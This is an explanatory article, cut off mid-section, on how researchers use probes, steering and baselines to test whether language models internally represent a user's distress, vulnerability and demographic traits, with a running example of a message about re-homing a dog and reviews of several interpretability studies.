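# Do language models internally represent a user's emotional state and vulnerability?

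## Activations, probes and steering

A large language model is a program that predicts what text comes next, and chatbots run on such models. To answer a message, the model turns the words into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists many times before it produces a reply. Researchers with access to the model can record the numbers, train small classifiers on them, and change them while the model is running. Some of this research is about the user, and its central question is whether the model's internal activity represents how the user feels and how easily the user could come to harm, or only the words in the message.

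In this section, distress means current emotional suffering, whether or not the person expresses it. Vulnerability means a higher likelihood of harm because of lasting traits or present circumstances, and a vulnerable person may feel fine.

If a model had a reliable internal sign of a user's distress, a chatbot could use it to respond with care before the user asks for help. The sign would also reveal the user's state of mind without their consent.

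One recurring example is a user who writes, "I've given my dog to my sister. Can you help me word a note to my landlord?" The message contains no emotion words, and the most ordinary explanation is that the user is moving house. In *Investigating the Reasons behind Companion Animal Relinquishment*, Kisley, Chung and Levitt (2024) reviewed 2,836 records of cats and dogs that owners surrendered to a US shelter. Housing or moving was the reason in 18% of them. *Reasons for Guardian-Relinquishment of Dogs to Shelters*, a study from British Columbia, also lists moving, landlords' rules and the lack of pet-friendly housing among the reasons that owners often report.

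The message is also consistent with suicide planning. The US National Institute of Mental Health's *Warning Signs of Suicide* (2025) lists giving away important items, alongside saying goodbye and making a will. *Can Pets Prevent Suicide?* (Van Buiten, Turner and colleagues, 2025), a review of 30 studies, advises clinicians to find out the reason when a person already at risk plans to re-home a beloved pet, because this may indicate suicide planning. Nothing in the message establishes that the user is already at risk. However, several studies in the review link the loss of a pet to suicide risk, and in others people described caring for an animal as a reason to stay alive. A user who really is just moving house may therefore still have lost an important source of support.

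### From text to activations

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. According to *COMS 4705*, Columbia University's course on natural language processing, common words mostly get their own token, while uncommon ones are split into several pieces, sometimes as small as single characters or bytes. Frequency matters more than length, so in the course's example "undoubtedly" stays whole while "beeaaaach" is split. "Dog", "sister" and "landlord" are common enough that each is probably one token in most models.

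Each token then gets a vector, a list of numbers, from a lookup table. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied Meta's open chat model LLaMa2Chat-13B, which uses 5,120 numbers per token. At this stage the vector for "dog" carries no information about the rest of the message, so it would be much the same in a joke about dogs.

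The layers change that. Almost all current language models are transformers, the design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for the purpose. A transformer is a stack of layers, and the survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, sets out what one layer does to each token's vector. Leaving aside some rescaling, it comes to a sum:

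new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part of a layer brings in information from the vectors of other tokens. The feed-forward part then does further computation on the token's updated vector. Because each layer adds to what is already there, the vector is a running total of the layers' contributions so far, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. From here on, "activation" means the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token.

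In these models, the attention output for a token depends only on the previous layer's vectors for that token and the ones before it, as shown by the equations in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025). In the running example, the activation for "dog" therefore cannot contain anything about the landlord, who is mentioned later, while the activation for the closing question mark can draw on both sentences. An inference that depends on both the dog and the landlord can appear only late in the message, if it appears at all. Researchers often measure at the last token for this reason, and because the model computes its next word from there.

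### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label, such as "distressed", from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher runs labeled messages through the model and saves each message's activations at a chosen layer, either at one token or averaged over all tokens. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the labels from these activations, without changing the language model's weights.

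The commonest kind is linear. It computes a single score for each message:

score = w·x + b

The probe's score is w · x + b, where x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number in x by its weight and adding up the results. For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, x = (2, 1), and training has produced w = (0.8, −0.5) and b = −0.4. The score is then 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.7, so a probe with a threshold of zero flags the message. A logistic probe, which Chen and colleagues used, also converts the score to a value between 0 and 1, so 0.7 becomes about 0.67. Training adjusts w and b until distressed messages tend to score high and others low, often with a penalty on large weights to reduce the influence of quirks in a few examples.

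The vector w defines a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the score measures how far along it a message lies.

A probe with 5,120 weights and a few thousand training examples can fit those examples by chance, so only its score on examples left out of training is worth quoting. Chen and colleagues trained on 80% of their conversations and tested on the other 20%, separately at every layer. If two excerpts from the same conversation land on opposite sides of the split, the probe can score well just by recognising the conversation. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), which compares what a probe can recover from a model with what the model itself reports, avoids this in one experiment by keeping all the examples from one passage on the same side. Trying many layers and settings and quoting the best result can also inflate the score, though less obviously.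 *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) picks its settings by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest), then tests the best ones on 152 held-out samples.

A probe's results can also depend on where in the text the researcher measures. Chen and colleagues appended an unfinished sentence to each conversation, "I think the [attribute] of this user is", with "age" or "gender" filled in, and trained probes on its last token. The model is about to complete a guess about the user at that point, so one would expect its activations to encode the guess. They may not encode the same information when nobody has raised the subject. The team also trained probes on the end of the user's own last message. For a distress probe on the dog message, the equivalent choice would be between measuring after "I think the mood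 of this user is" and measuring after "landlord?"

Even a very good held-out score may prove little, since the probe may have found nothing that a simple word count would have missed.

### Steering

A probe finds a correlation, and the direction that best separates two groups can be a very poor guide to what causes the difference between them. *Probes*, a set of lecture slides from CS 221M, gives the example of a professor who wants more students to pass the final exam. Students who pass tend to have higher grades and hand in more assignments, and the two are correlated. A classifier may still put a positive weight on grades and a negative weight on assignments because that combination best separates students who pass from those who fail. The negative weight doesn't show that handing in fewer assignments would help students pass.

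Steering is an experiment in which the researcher changes the activations and observes the effect on the model's behaviour. The simplest method that Zhang and colleagues describe is to average the activations over texts that have some property, then subtract the average over texts that lack it. The result is a direction v. While the model is writing, the researcher replaces the activation x with x + α·v, where α sets the strength of the change.

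Researchers can also remove a direction from an activation. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) both adds and removes the direction that separates one output language from another. To remove it, the paper measures how far an activation lies from the average along that direction and subtracts that amount, which leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. If adding v changes the reply, the later layers respond to v, whereas a change after removing v means the model was already relying on it in that case.

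Pushing a model's activations hard enough in almost any direction will change what it writes, so steering experiments need controls. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) counts a direction as causal only if its effect clearly exceeds that of 100 random directions of the same size and of 10 directions with an irrelevant meaning. A direction can be excellent for detection and still fail this test. Activation patching is a related method that replaces activations instead of adding a direction to them. Tak and colleagues took activations from the model's pass over one person's account of an emotional event, pasted them into its pass over an account with a different emotion, and checked whether the model then predicted the first account's emotion.

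The researcher also needs a behaviour to measure. Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each user attribute, chosen so that a sensible answer might depend on it (for gender, how to style one's hair for a formal event). They steered the model towards two contrasting users and had GPT-4 judge which reply fitted which user. For distress, one could add a "distress" direction without changing the dog message and see whether the reply changes from a brisk note about the tenancy to one that first asks how the user is doing. One could then remove the direction while the model answers an openly desperate message and see whether the concern disappears.

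Directions computed from average activations often capture other features too, as Zhang and colleagues warn, and distressed messages may well differ from calm ones in length or formality as well as mood. A direction for one emotion concept, known as an emotion vector, also does not necessarily represent anything about the user.

### Counting a detector's errors

Suppose a probe scores nine messages. Four come from distressed users and get 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. Five come from users who are not distressed and get 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The detection rate is the share of distressed users whom the probe flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the other users whom it flags. Both depend on the threshold:

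| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

AUROC sums up the whole trade-off in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen distressed user scores above a randomly chosen user who is not distressed. The four distressed users and five others here form 20 pairs. The distressed user's message at 0.9 scores above all five of the others, the messages at 0.7 and 0.6 score above four each, and the one at 0.3 scores above two. The distressed user therefore scores higher in 15 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The same definition applies wherever cases are ranked by a score, and *Thrifty wide-context models of B cell receptor somatic hypermutation*, an immunology paper, also uses it.

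That paper also points out that the true labels alone determine the denominator of each of the two rates, so neither rate depends on how common distress is. The share of alarms that are correct, called the positive predictive value, does depend on it. At the middle threshold, this share is as high as 3 in 4 only because nearly half of these invented users are distressed.

### What the user feels, and four other things

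All of these numbers measure agreement with a label, but in this field the label can stand for quite different things, five of which are easy to confuse.

| | How a study can get at it | In the dog message |
|---|---|---|
| What the user feels | Asking the user | Unknown: relief, grief, despair or nothing much |
| What the user expresses | Examining the text | A fact about a dog and a request for help |
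| What a human reader would judge | Asking other people to label the text | Probably "neutral", or worry from a reader who knows the warning signs |
| What the activations carry | Probes and steering | Open to experiment |
| What the model says about the user | Asking the model, or looking at its reply | Perhaps nothing, if it simply drafts the note |

Writers and readers often disagree about emotion, even in ordinary posts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled their own posts from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six other people and five language models then labelled each post. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement with the writer ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The language models did better than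 the human readers on most emotions, but still not well. The writers labelled the emotions they believed their posts *expressed*, which may differ from what they felt when writing. Labels could be even further from the user's feelings on a message like the one about the dog, where the user may not be expressing any emotion.

The source of a probe's labels affects what the probe can show. Chen and colleagues had language models role-play users of a given age or education, so their labels record role-play instructions and involve no real users. Tak and colleagues used people's own reports of what they had felt, which are much better evidence of a user's emotional state. However, to find where in the model the processing happens, they analysed only the texts on which the model's answer matched the report. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it makes "what the writer felt" and "what the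 model would say" the same label in their data, so a probe trained on it cannot distinguish the two.

A model's activations and its answers can also differ. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, probes on five models classified code as secure or insecure with 72–77% accuracy, while the same models scored 49–52%, about chance, when asked a yes-or-no question. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the probes had been trained on similar code, and the models had no such training for the question. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a model's answer as a full account of what its activations carry. If a chatbot drafts the note to the landlord and says nothing about the user, we learn very little about whether its activations registered the dog.

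## What counts as representing a user

Suppose a probe could identify, from activations alone, the users who had given away a dog in despair. The activations would then carry information about despair, but that does not necessarily mean the model represents it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age, yet nobody thinks the tree is keeping track of its age. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, complains that machine-learning researchers use "representation" for practically anything on the causal path between a network's input and its output.

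Philosophers have proposed stricter standards. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to do its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Yetman has a similar account and illustrates it with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and about the ink the printer had in stock. It represents only the streets, because people use the information about the streets to find their way and don't use the information about the ink.

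For a claim about a user's emotional state, these ideas come down to four tests.

| Test | The objection behind it |
|---|---|
| Beyond the wording: the probe does better than simple features of the text | The words alone may give the answer away |
| About the user: the reading follows the person who is writing | The probe may have found a sad topic, or the sympathetic reply that the model is about to write |
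| Agreement with behaviour: the reading matches what the model assumes about the user when it replies | The probe may match the researcher's labels while the model treats the user quite differently |
| Control: changing the activations changes the replies to fit | The model may carry information that it never uses |

### The sceptic's case

Every text encoder, meaning any system that turns text into numbers, separates sad sentences from happy ones. Even word counts are enough, because sad sentences contain more words like "crying" and "alone". Crude encoders also capture less obvious properties. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested one that adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence, and a probe on the sum recovered the tense of the main verb with 84% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the improvement over guessing came from the pretrained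 word vectors, since accuracy fell to 60% when the vectors started out random. A large language model will almost certainly separate distressed messages from calm ones too, so a sceptic can argue that finding a "distress direction" adds nothing new to what we know about how the model treats its users. The sceptic can also point out that a model's activations are computed from the text, so they cannot contain more information about the user than the text does.

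The mathematical point is correct, but information can be present in a text and still be hard to extract. The list of moves in a game of Othello fixes the colour of every disc, but someone who has only the list must work out which discs have flipped. Researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT on such lists, without giving it a board or the rules. As Yetman recounts, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time after training on data that left out a quarter of the possible games, which is hard to explain if the model merely looks up memorised games. So a model can work something out from its input. The sceptic's argument still supplies a useful baseline, since a distress probe has to predict distress better than word counts alone do.

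### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, makes that baseline part of the score. The floor is how well simple features of the input predict the label without any help from the model. The ceiling is the best prediction that the full input allows, and the gap between the two is the headroom. A probe's normalised score is the share of the headroom that it covers:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

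Garg defines these quantities for R², the share of the variation in a numerical target that a prediction accounts for. In that case

floor = 1 − (average variance of the target once the simple features are known) / (total variance of the target)

and the ceiling has the same form, with the full input in place of the simple features. For categories such as "distressed" and "not distressed", Garg uses accuracy instead of R².

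In a hypothetical example, researchers test distress probe A on messages in which most users say how they feel, and distress probe B on messages in which most do not.

| | Floor | Ceiling | Probe's accuracy | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.02 / 0.06 = 0.33 |
| Probe B | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.36 = 0.56 |

Probe B is much less accurate than probe A but is stronger evidence that the model has inferred something. Probe A's score is also fragile. If a slightly better word-based classifier raised both floors by 0.02, U would fall to 0 for probe A but only to 0.53 for probe B. Garg therefore puts little weight on U when the headroom is only a few points, and compares the probe directly with the floor.

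Without headroom, we can learn almost nothing about the model from a probe's score. If every distressed user in a dataset writes "I feel hopeless", that raises the floor to the ceiling. If the messages are all like the one about the dog, which leaves the user's feelings open, no reader could do well, and that lowers the ceiling towards the floor. When a probe fails to clear a high floor, the model may still have the representation. Garg makes this point about the user-attribute probes of Chen and colleagues, whose scores word counts could nearly match.

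The floor depends on which simple features the researcher allows. For Othello, Garg used one that records who placed each disc and when, but ignores all flips. It predicted whether a square was black, white or empty with 80% accuracy, while a linear probe on the model's activations reached only 74%. But with the labels "belongs to the player whose turn it is", "belongs to the opponent" and "empty", the probe reached 99% against a floor of 81%. For text, *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes models for information about who wrote a text, uses a thorough set of baselines. It compares its probes with classifiers trained on runs of letters, on words and word pairs, and on 14 surface statistics such as sentence length and punctuation. Another baseline averages the vectors of the text's tokens before the first layer has processed them, which is close to the sceptic's crude encoder.

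A probe can also score highly because it has learned the task itself, even if the model doesn't represent the property being tested. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech (such as noun or verb) from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

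| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes look equally good if we ignore how much the neural network could have memorised. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, but selectivity is an imperfect measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Activations that clearly identify each word make memorising easier for any probe.

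### The user or the topic

A probe can outperform the word counts and still fail to measure an attribute of the user. Viegas (2024), one of Chen's co-authors, gave the example of a user who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" The team's probe for socioeconomic status classified the user as wealthy, and Viegas asked whether it had captured an attribute of the user or only of the user's words.

A probe meant to detect a user's distress can easily detect a distressing topic instead. A social worker who asks about a client's suicide risk is writing about despair but may not be distressed, and the same is true of a novelist who wants a farewell letter for a character. A probe may also pick up the tone of the coming reply, especially if it reads the last token. Someone who asks for the wording of a condolence card will get a sad reply but may be perfectly cheerful, while a desperate user who asks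 for a spreadsheet formula may get just the formula. Sad users, sad topics and gentle replies mostly occur together in ordinary conversations, so a probe trained on those conversations need not distinguish between them. The test data must deliberately include conversations where they occur separately.

Control tasks can also help show whether a distress probe has learned only which topics are sad. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used two controls to check whether its probes scored well just by detecting how far into a chain of reasoning an activation came from. One gave all activations from the same position a single random label. The other shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position, so that only position remained informative. The real probes beat the shuffled version by an average of 0.28 in AUROC on one model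 and 0.26 on another. A similar control for distress could shuffle the labels within each topic, for example among all the messages about pets, then among all the messages about debt. If a probe does no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, it has learned only which topics are sad.

Some evidence suggests that probes trained on explicit statements about a user learn to recognize the statements themselves. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) put sentences that reveal an attribute in front of unrelated requests and trained probes on the resulting activations. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the probes scored 0.99 on more examples of the same kind but 0.43 on natural conversations. The scores are macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and gives every category equal weight. Probes trained on natural conversations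 scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the explicit statements. Some of the first probes' drop may come from the labels, because the natural conversations were labeled with the model's own guesses about the user. Even so, the drop is large enough to cast doubt on any distress probe trained only on examples that state the distress explicitly.

The cleanest way to separate the effect of the user from that of the topic is to keep the request the same and change only who seems to be making it. Holmov and colleagues did this inside the model and found that changing the user's apparent intentions affected how often the model refused the same request.

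### A belief that can be wrong

The dog's owner might be happily moving to a flat that doesn't allow pets while the model treats the owner as suicidal. A probe that reads "suicidal" from the model's activations would then be correct about the model, even though the model is wrong about the owner. If the aim is to find out what the model represents, the probe should be scored against how the model represents the user, even when that representation is false.

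*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) defines a representation as something that can be false, unlike information, which is whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history and is always true. Harding distinguishes two ways a model could fail the dog's owner if the owner really is in danger. The model's activations may carry no information about this kind of danger in any conversation, in which case the model doesn't represent it at all. Or the activations may generally distinguish users in danger from others, but the later layers may treat this particular user as safe, which would be misrepresentation. Harding's test for misrepresentation is to correct the activation, change nothing else, and see whether the output improves.

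Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of the definition because a representation can guide successful action without being accurate. A map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly is mostly wrong, but it works perfectly well for a driver who stays on the highways. Such a map still misrepresents the city, so this disagreement is about whether a researcher must demonstrate error before calling something a representation. For a user's emotional state, it seems sensible to look for errors anyway, because a reading that follows the model's mistakes is much better evidence about the model than one that is right whenever the text makes the answer obvious.

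To score a probe against the model's belief, one needs a way to find out what the belief is. ("Belief" here is shorthand for an assumption that shows in the model's answers, and implies nothing about a mental life.) Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a study from the research organisation Transluce, do it indirectly. They continue the conversation with questions whose answers depend on the attribute. For nationality, one such question is where to renew a driver's licence, and a reply that names an office in Tokyo gives the assumption away. A second language model reads the replies and judges what each one assumes, and the average or majority verdict is the **revealed belief**. They then define two standards for whatever method extracts the user model from the activations:

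- **Consistency** is how often the extracted attribute matches the revealed belief.
- **Control** is how often the revealed belief changes to a chosen value after the researcher has edited the activations towards that value.

Holmov and colleagues ask the model about the user more directly, with multiple-choice questions. One of their 13 attributes is perceived emotional state, with the options neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad and excited. They vary the phrasing and rotate the options to cancel out any bias toward a particular option, such as A. Multiple choice is easy to score, but it forces a guess that the model may not make unprompted. The indirect questions are closer to what a user would experience, though they can also be biased. When Choi and colleagues asked two Llama models to "write a story about me", the main character was nearly always female. So in one of their datasets,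 they also measure what the model assumes when it has no information about the user. For distress, the equivalent would be to ask the model "What should I do this weekend?" with and without the earlier conversation.

### Information that goes unused

A probe could pass every test so far and still detect something that has no effect on the model's replies. Ravichander and colleagues trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. Probes on the trained encoders still recovered tense with 78–83% accuracy, about as well as when the training sentences varied in tense. In a further experiment with synthetic data, the encoders retained features that were just noise for the task.

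More recently, *Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) examined how a model represents its conversation partner's expertise. The 80-layer model Llama-3.3-70B played both sides of 28 research-planning conversations between partners at four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, who never stated their credentials. A probe at layer 8 identified the partner's level with 79% accuracy, against 32% for surface features of the text and 25% for guessing, so the result comfortably passes the wording test. The experimenters then paired conversations that differed in one partner's expertise, added the difference in activations to one of the pair, and measured how much of it reached the last layer, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The score was 0.01 at layer 8, where the probe worked best, and 0.86 at layer 36. Adding the difference at late layers altered about one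 in three of the model's five most likely next tokens, while adding it at layer 8 altered almost none.

Some of that rise is unsurprising, because a change made at a later layer has fewer layers left to pass through. The study also used only one model, on conversations that the model itself had written. But the best layer for reading an attribute can clearly be a very poor one for changing it, and probing only layer 8 would not have revealed this.

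Researchers have controlled Othello-GPT's moves by editing its activations. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how, when they edit the activations to represent a black disc as white, the model goes on to make moves that suit the edited board. Because the change in moves fits the content of the edit, it is much stronger evidence of representation than an arbitrary change would be. Similarly, if editing a supposed representation of distress only made replies longer or more formal, that wouldn't count as evidence that the model represents distress.

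Edits also tend to change information they weren't meant to change. Harding requires an intervention to leave the model's other information as it was, and explains why with the sentence "The man with the children … at us". A model that fills the gap with "waves" rather than "wave" seems to be using the fact that "man" is singular. If a researcher removes that fact and the model no longer clearly favors either verb, the result seems to confirm this explanation, but the edit may have disrupted the model's analysis of the whole sentence. When Holmov and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards a different belief about one attribute of the user, 78% of its answers about that attribute flipped, compared with 13% for a random direction of the same size. The steering also flipped 37% of its answers about the 12 other attributes, so although it changed the model's picture of the user, it is hard to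 say that it changed only one belief.

Even a consistent and controllable reading need not be the definitive representation of the attribute. Choi and colleagues concede that several readings might qualify, and that a model's "true" representation of its user may not be well defined. They settle for predicting what the model will do, including after edits. That standard seems right, since what happens to the user depends on the model's replies.

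### The tests on the dog message

A statistical test needs more than one message, so the first step is to write a few hundred variants of "I've given my dog to my sister. Can you help me word a note to my landlord?" The probe's maximum score depends on the label it has to predict. It is low if the label is how the user really feels, because the text leaves that open, but it may be close to 1 if the label is the model's revealed belief about the user, because the model forms that belief from the text alone.

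The variants should reuse the same words to keep the baseline's accuracy low. "My sister has given me her dog. Can you help me word a note to my landlord?" has nearly the same vocabulary but describes a gain, so it will be hard to classify from word counts alone. Word pairs will work a little better, so the baseline should include them.

Another variant could test whether the probe's score reflects the user's state by moving the loss to someone else: "My tenant has given her dog to her sister. Can you help me word a note to her?" The topic and the kind of reply are the same, but the person who may be in trouble is the tenant, not the user. If the probe gives this message the same score as the original, it is detecting the topic rather than the user's state.

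To test agreement with behaviour, one could let the model draft the note and then ask, "What should I do this weekend?" Packing tips would suggest that the model treats the user as someone moving house, and advice to spend time with a friend might suggest that it treats the user as someone having a hard time. Plenty of people get told to see friends, so it is essential to compare this advice with what the model recommends when it has no information about the user.

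The last step is to remove the direction that the probe found and ask about the weekend again. If the model was using that direction, its advice should move back towards the default, while the note to the landlord stays just as good and the model's guess about the user's age doesn't change. Removing a random direction should not shift the advice in this way.

The results could well be mixed. The model might register the loss of the dog and attribute it to the right person but then not use that information, just as Llama-3.3-70B did not use the early trace of its partner's expertise. That would be a poor user model, since it would not affect anything the user sees. A separate detector could still use the information, as long as it can read the signal.

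## What models infer about who is speaking

Most research on user models concerns lasting attributes, such as age, gender, education and social class. These are easier to study than distress because a researcher can assign them to an invented user, or ask a real user once and rely on the answer for the whole conversation.

Models can guess a writer's demographics when asked. *Language Models Model Us*, a forum post, describes how GPT-3.5 did this from essays. In 2024, Chen and colleagues investigated whether a chatbot also makes these guesses without being asked, and whether they shape its replies.

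In the main experiment, GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat played the users, producing between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute. The reading probes used LLaMa2Chat's activations after the added half-sentence about the user and classified 94–98% of held-out conversations correctly. The control probes, which also provided the steering directions, used activations from the end of the user's own message and classified 91–96% correctly.

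Steering made the replies better suited to the chosen kind of user, according to GPT-4's evaluation. It changed their content as well as their tone. In one example, steering the model towards a different social class changed its answer about flights to Hawaii.

### What the words give away

Garg tried to predict the same labels from the same conversations without a language model, using only single words, word pairs and short runs of letters.

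| Attribute | Guessing | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Social class | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

A classifier that used only the words on the user's side of the conversation scored 0.91–0.98, so the clues are in what the role-played users wrote. The role-players had instructions to be a teenager or a rich person and presumably made it obvious. Every reading probe scored within the margin of error of the word-based classifier, and every control probe scored slightly below it.

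Some of the clues may have nothing to do with the attribute. When Garg trained the word-based classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on LLaMa2Chat's, its accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.90 for class and 0.76 for gender. Garg explains the drop by saying that the classifier had partly learned GPT-3.5's style. This explanation looks weak for gender, because a classifier trained on LLaMa2Chat's own conversations reached only 0.77 on them. The men and women in those conversations may have been harder to tell apart.

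The published accuracies therefore leave open whether LLaMa2Chat has a user model, as Garg concludes. Chen and colleagues' test of their gender probes on Reddit comments gives a partial answer. The reading probe scored 0.85 and the control probe 0.70, so the reading probe must have learned something besides the habits of role-playing chatbots. It is unclear how much, because simple word-based classifiers can also detect gender from Reddit comments, and the comparison doesn't include a score based on wording alone.

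### Whether the steering results survive

Garg's method doesn't test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds, so refuting the causal effect shown by steering would require a separate argument. A word count can match a probe's accuracy, but that doesn't explain why adding a direction to the activations changes the model's advice about hair.

It is less certain that the "female" direction represents the user's gender. If the labels almost coincide with certain wordings, the direction corresponds just as well to the sort of text a chatbot writes when it plays a woman. Adding it could bring dresses and make-up into a reply by association, without the model inferring anything about the user. GPT-4 would judge that reply to suit a woman, and the experiment would count it as a success.

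Viegas drew this alternative as a diagram with two routes from the user's message to the reply, one through a user model and one through "simple word associations". Adding a direction shows that the first route can influence replies. Causal mediation analysis can test whether it normally does. Researchers change a cue in the message so that the reply changes, then hold the supposed user model at its old value and measure how much of the change disappears. In a follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues applied this analysis to several open-weight chatbots (models whose weights anyone can download). Their results suggest that the user model does help determine the replies. They call the work "delicate" because the cues are subtle and other differences between the conversations can produce the same effect.

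In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) raise the related objection that the role-playing models in the original conversations mostly conveyed an attribute through stereotypes. A probe trained on these conversations cannot distinguish a woman from a person who talks about things that language models associate with women.

### Stated attributes and hints

Neplenbroek and colleagues addressed this by controlling both what the user states and what the user only hints at. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. The simulated user opens with an introduction that either states an attribute or reveals nothing about the user, then asks for advice in six further rounds. The topics are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypically associated with a group, such as beer for men and miso soup for Asian users. The team trained its probes only on the introductions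 and included a "no information" class so that the probes could also detect when the model had assumed nothing.

This design addresses much of Garg's objection, because a word-based classifier trained on introductions like "I am a 16-year-old" would not have learned what a mention of miso soup suggests about the user.

The three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, mostly retained the attributes a user stated while the conversation stayed neutral. Probe accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B remained above 90% throughout, but for OLMo 2 7B it dropped to 67% for age. When the user stated no attributes, all three models inferred them from the stereotyped topics, especially gender and race. For some groups, the inference overrode what the user had said. In one conversation, a man discusses clothing design and Gemma 2 9B infers that he is a woman.

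That error is better evidence of a user model than a correct reading would be. The text identifies the user as a man, so a probe that detected only stated facts would classify him as male. The probe might still be responding to clothing design as a "female" topic, but the team also asked the models questions whose answers depend on the user, and found that steering towards the stated identity countered the stereotype.

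Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, tested whether a probe can distinguish the user's attributes from someone else's. Their 2,500 training messages stated the user's gender, race and class and gave a different attribute to another person, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". A probe that reacts to the word "rich" wherever it occurs would do badly on these messages. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.98 on three models with 14 to 24 billion parameters, and above 0.92 on a much smaller one. They also did well on messages such as one in which a pregnant user describes a poor Black man who gave up his seat.

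The same probes were also tested on messages that stated no attribute. On the French model Magistral, they predicted the usual gender of a first name with an AUROC of 0.989 and the race associated with a surname with an AUROC of 0.984. When users mentioned their jobs, the rank correlation between inferred gender and the share of women in the occupation, according to US employment statistics, was 0.79–0.87 across the three larger models. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly. The correlation between inferred class and wages was weaker, at 0.70 for GPT-OSS and only about 0.4 for the other two.

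A classifier trained on "I'm a man" could not link the name Connor to men from word counts alone, but it could from ordinary word vectors, which already place words with similar associations near each other. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that earlier research found gender, race and class in vectors that assign each word a single list of numbers regardless of context. A baseline that averages such vectors would show how much the model's layers add. The name and job messages were all about the user, so it would also help to test a message about someone else, such as "My neighbour's name is Connor".

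Their steering experiments come closer to measuring the model's beliefs about the user than questions about hair do. Adding the race direction changed the model's guess about whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, and adding the gender direction changed its guess about whether the user's first name was Luna or Max.

They also found effects on ordinary advice. They put a sport that the user plays into the system prompt (hidden instructions that the model reads before the conversation), as a chatbot with memory might do, and asked which of two jobs would suit the user. With a male-associated sport, GPT-5 picked the stereotypically male job 83% of the time, clearly more often than with a female-associated one. When users instead wrote "as a man" or "as a woman", it declined to choose in over 98% of cases. A model's refusal to base advice on stated gender is therefore poor evidence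 that gender doesn't influence its advice.

However, the career result doesn't show that the influence depends on a user model. GPT-5's activations aren't public, and a model could associate a sport with a job directly. Removing the gender direction from GPT-OSS while it gives career advice would be a good test.

### Phrasing and names

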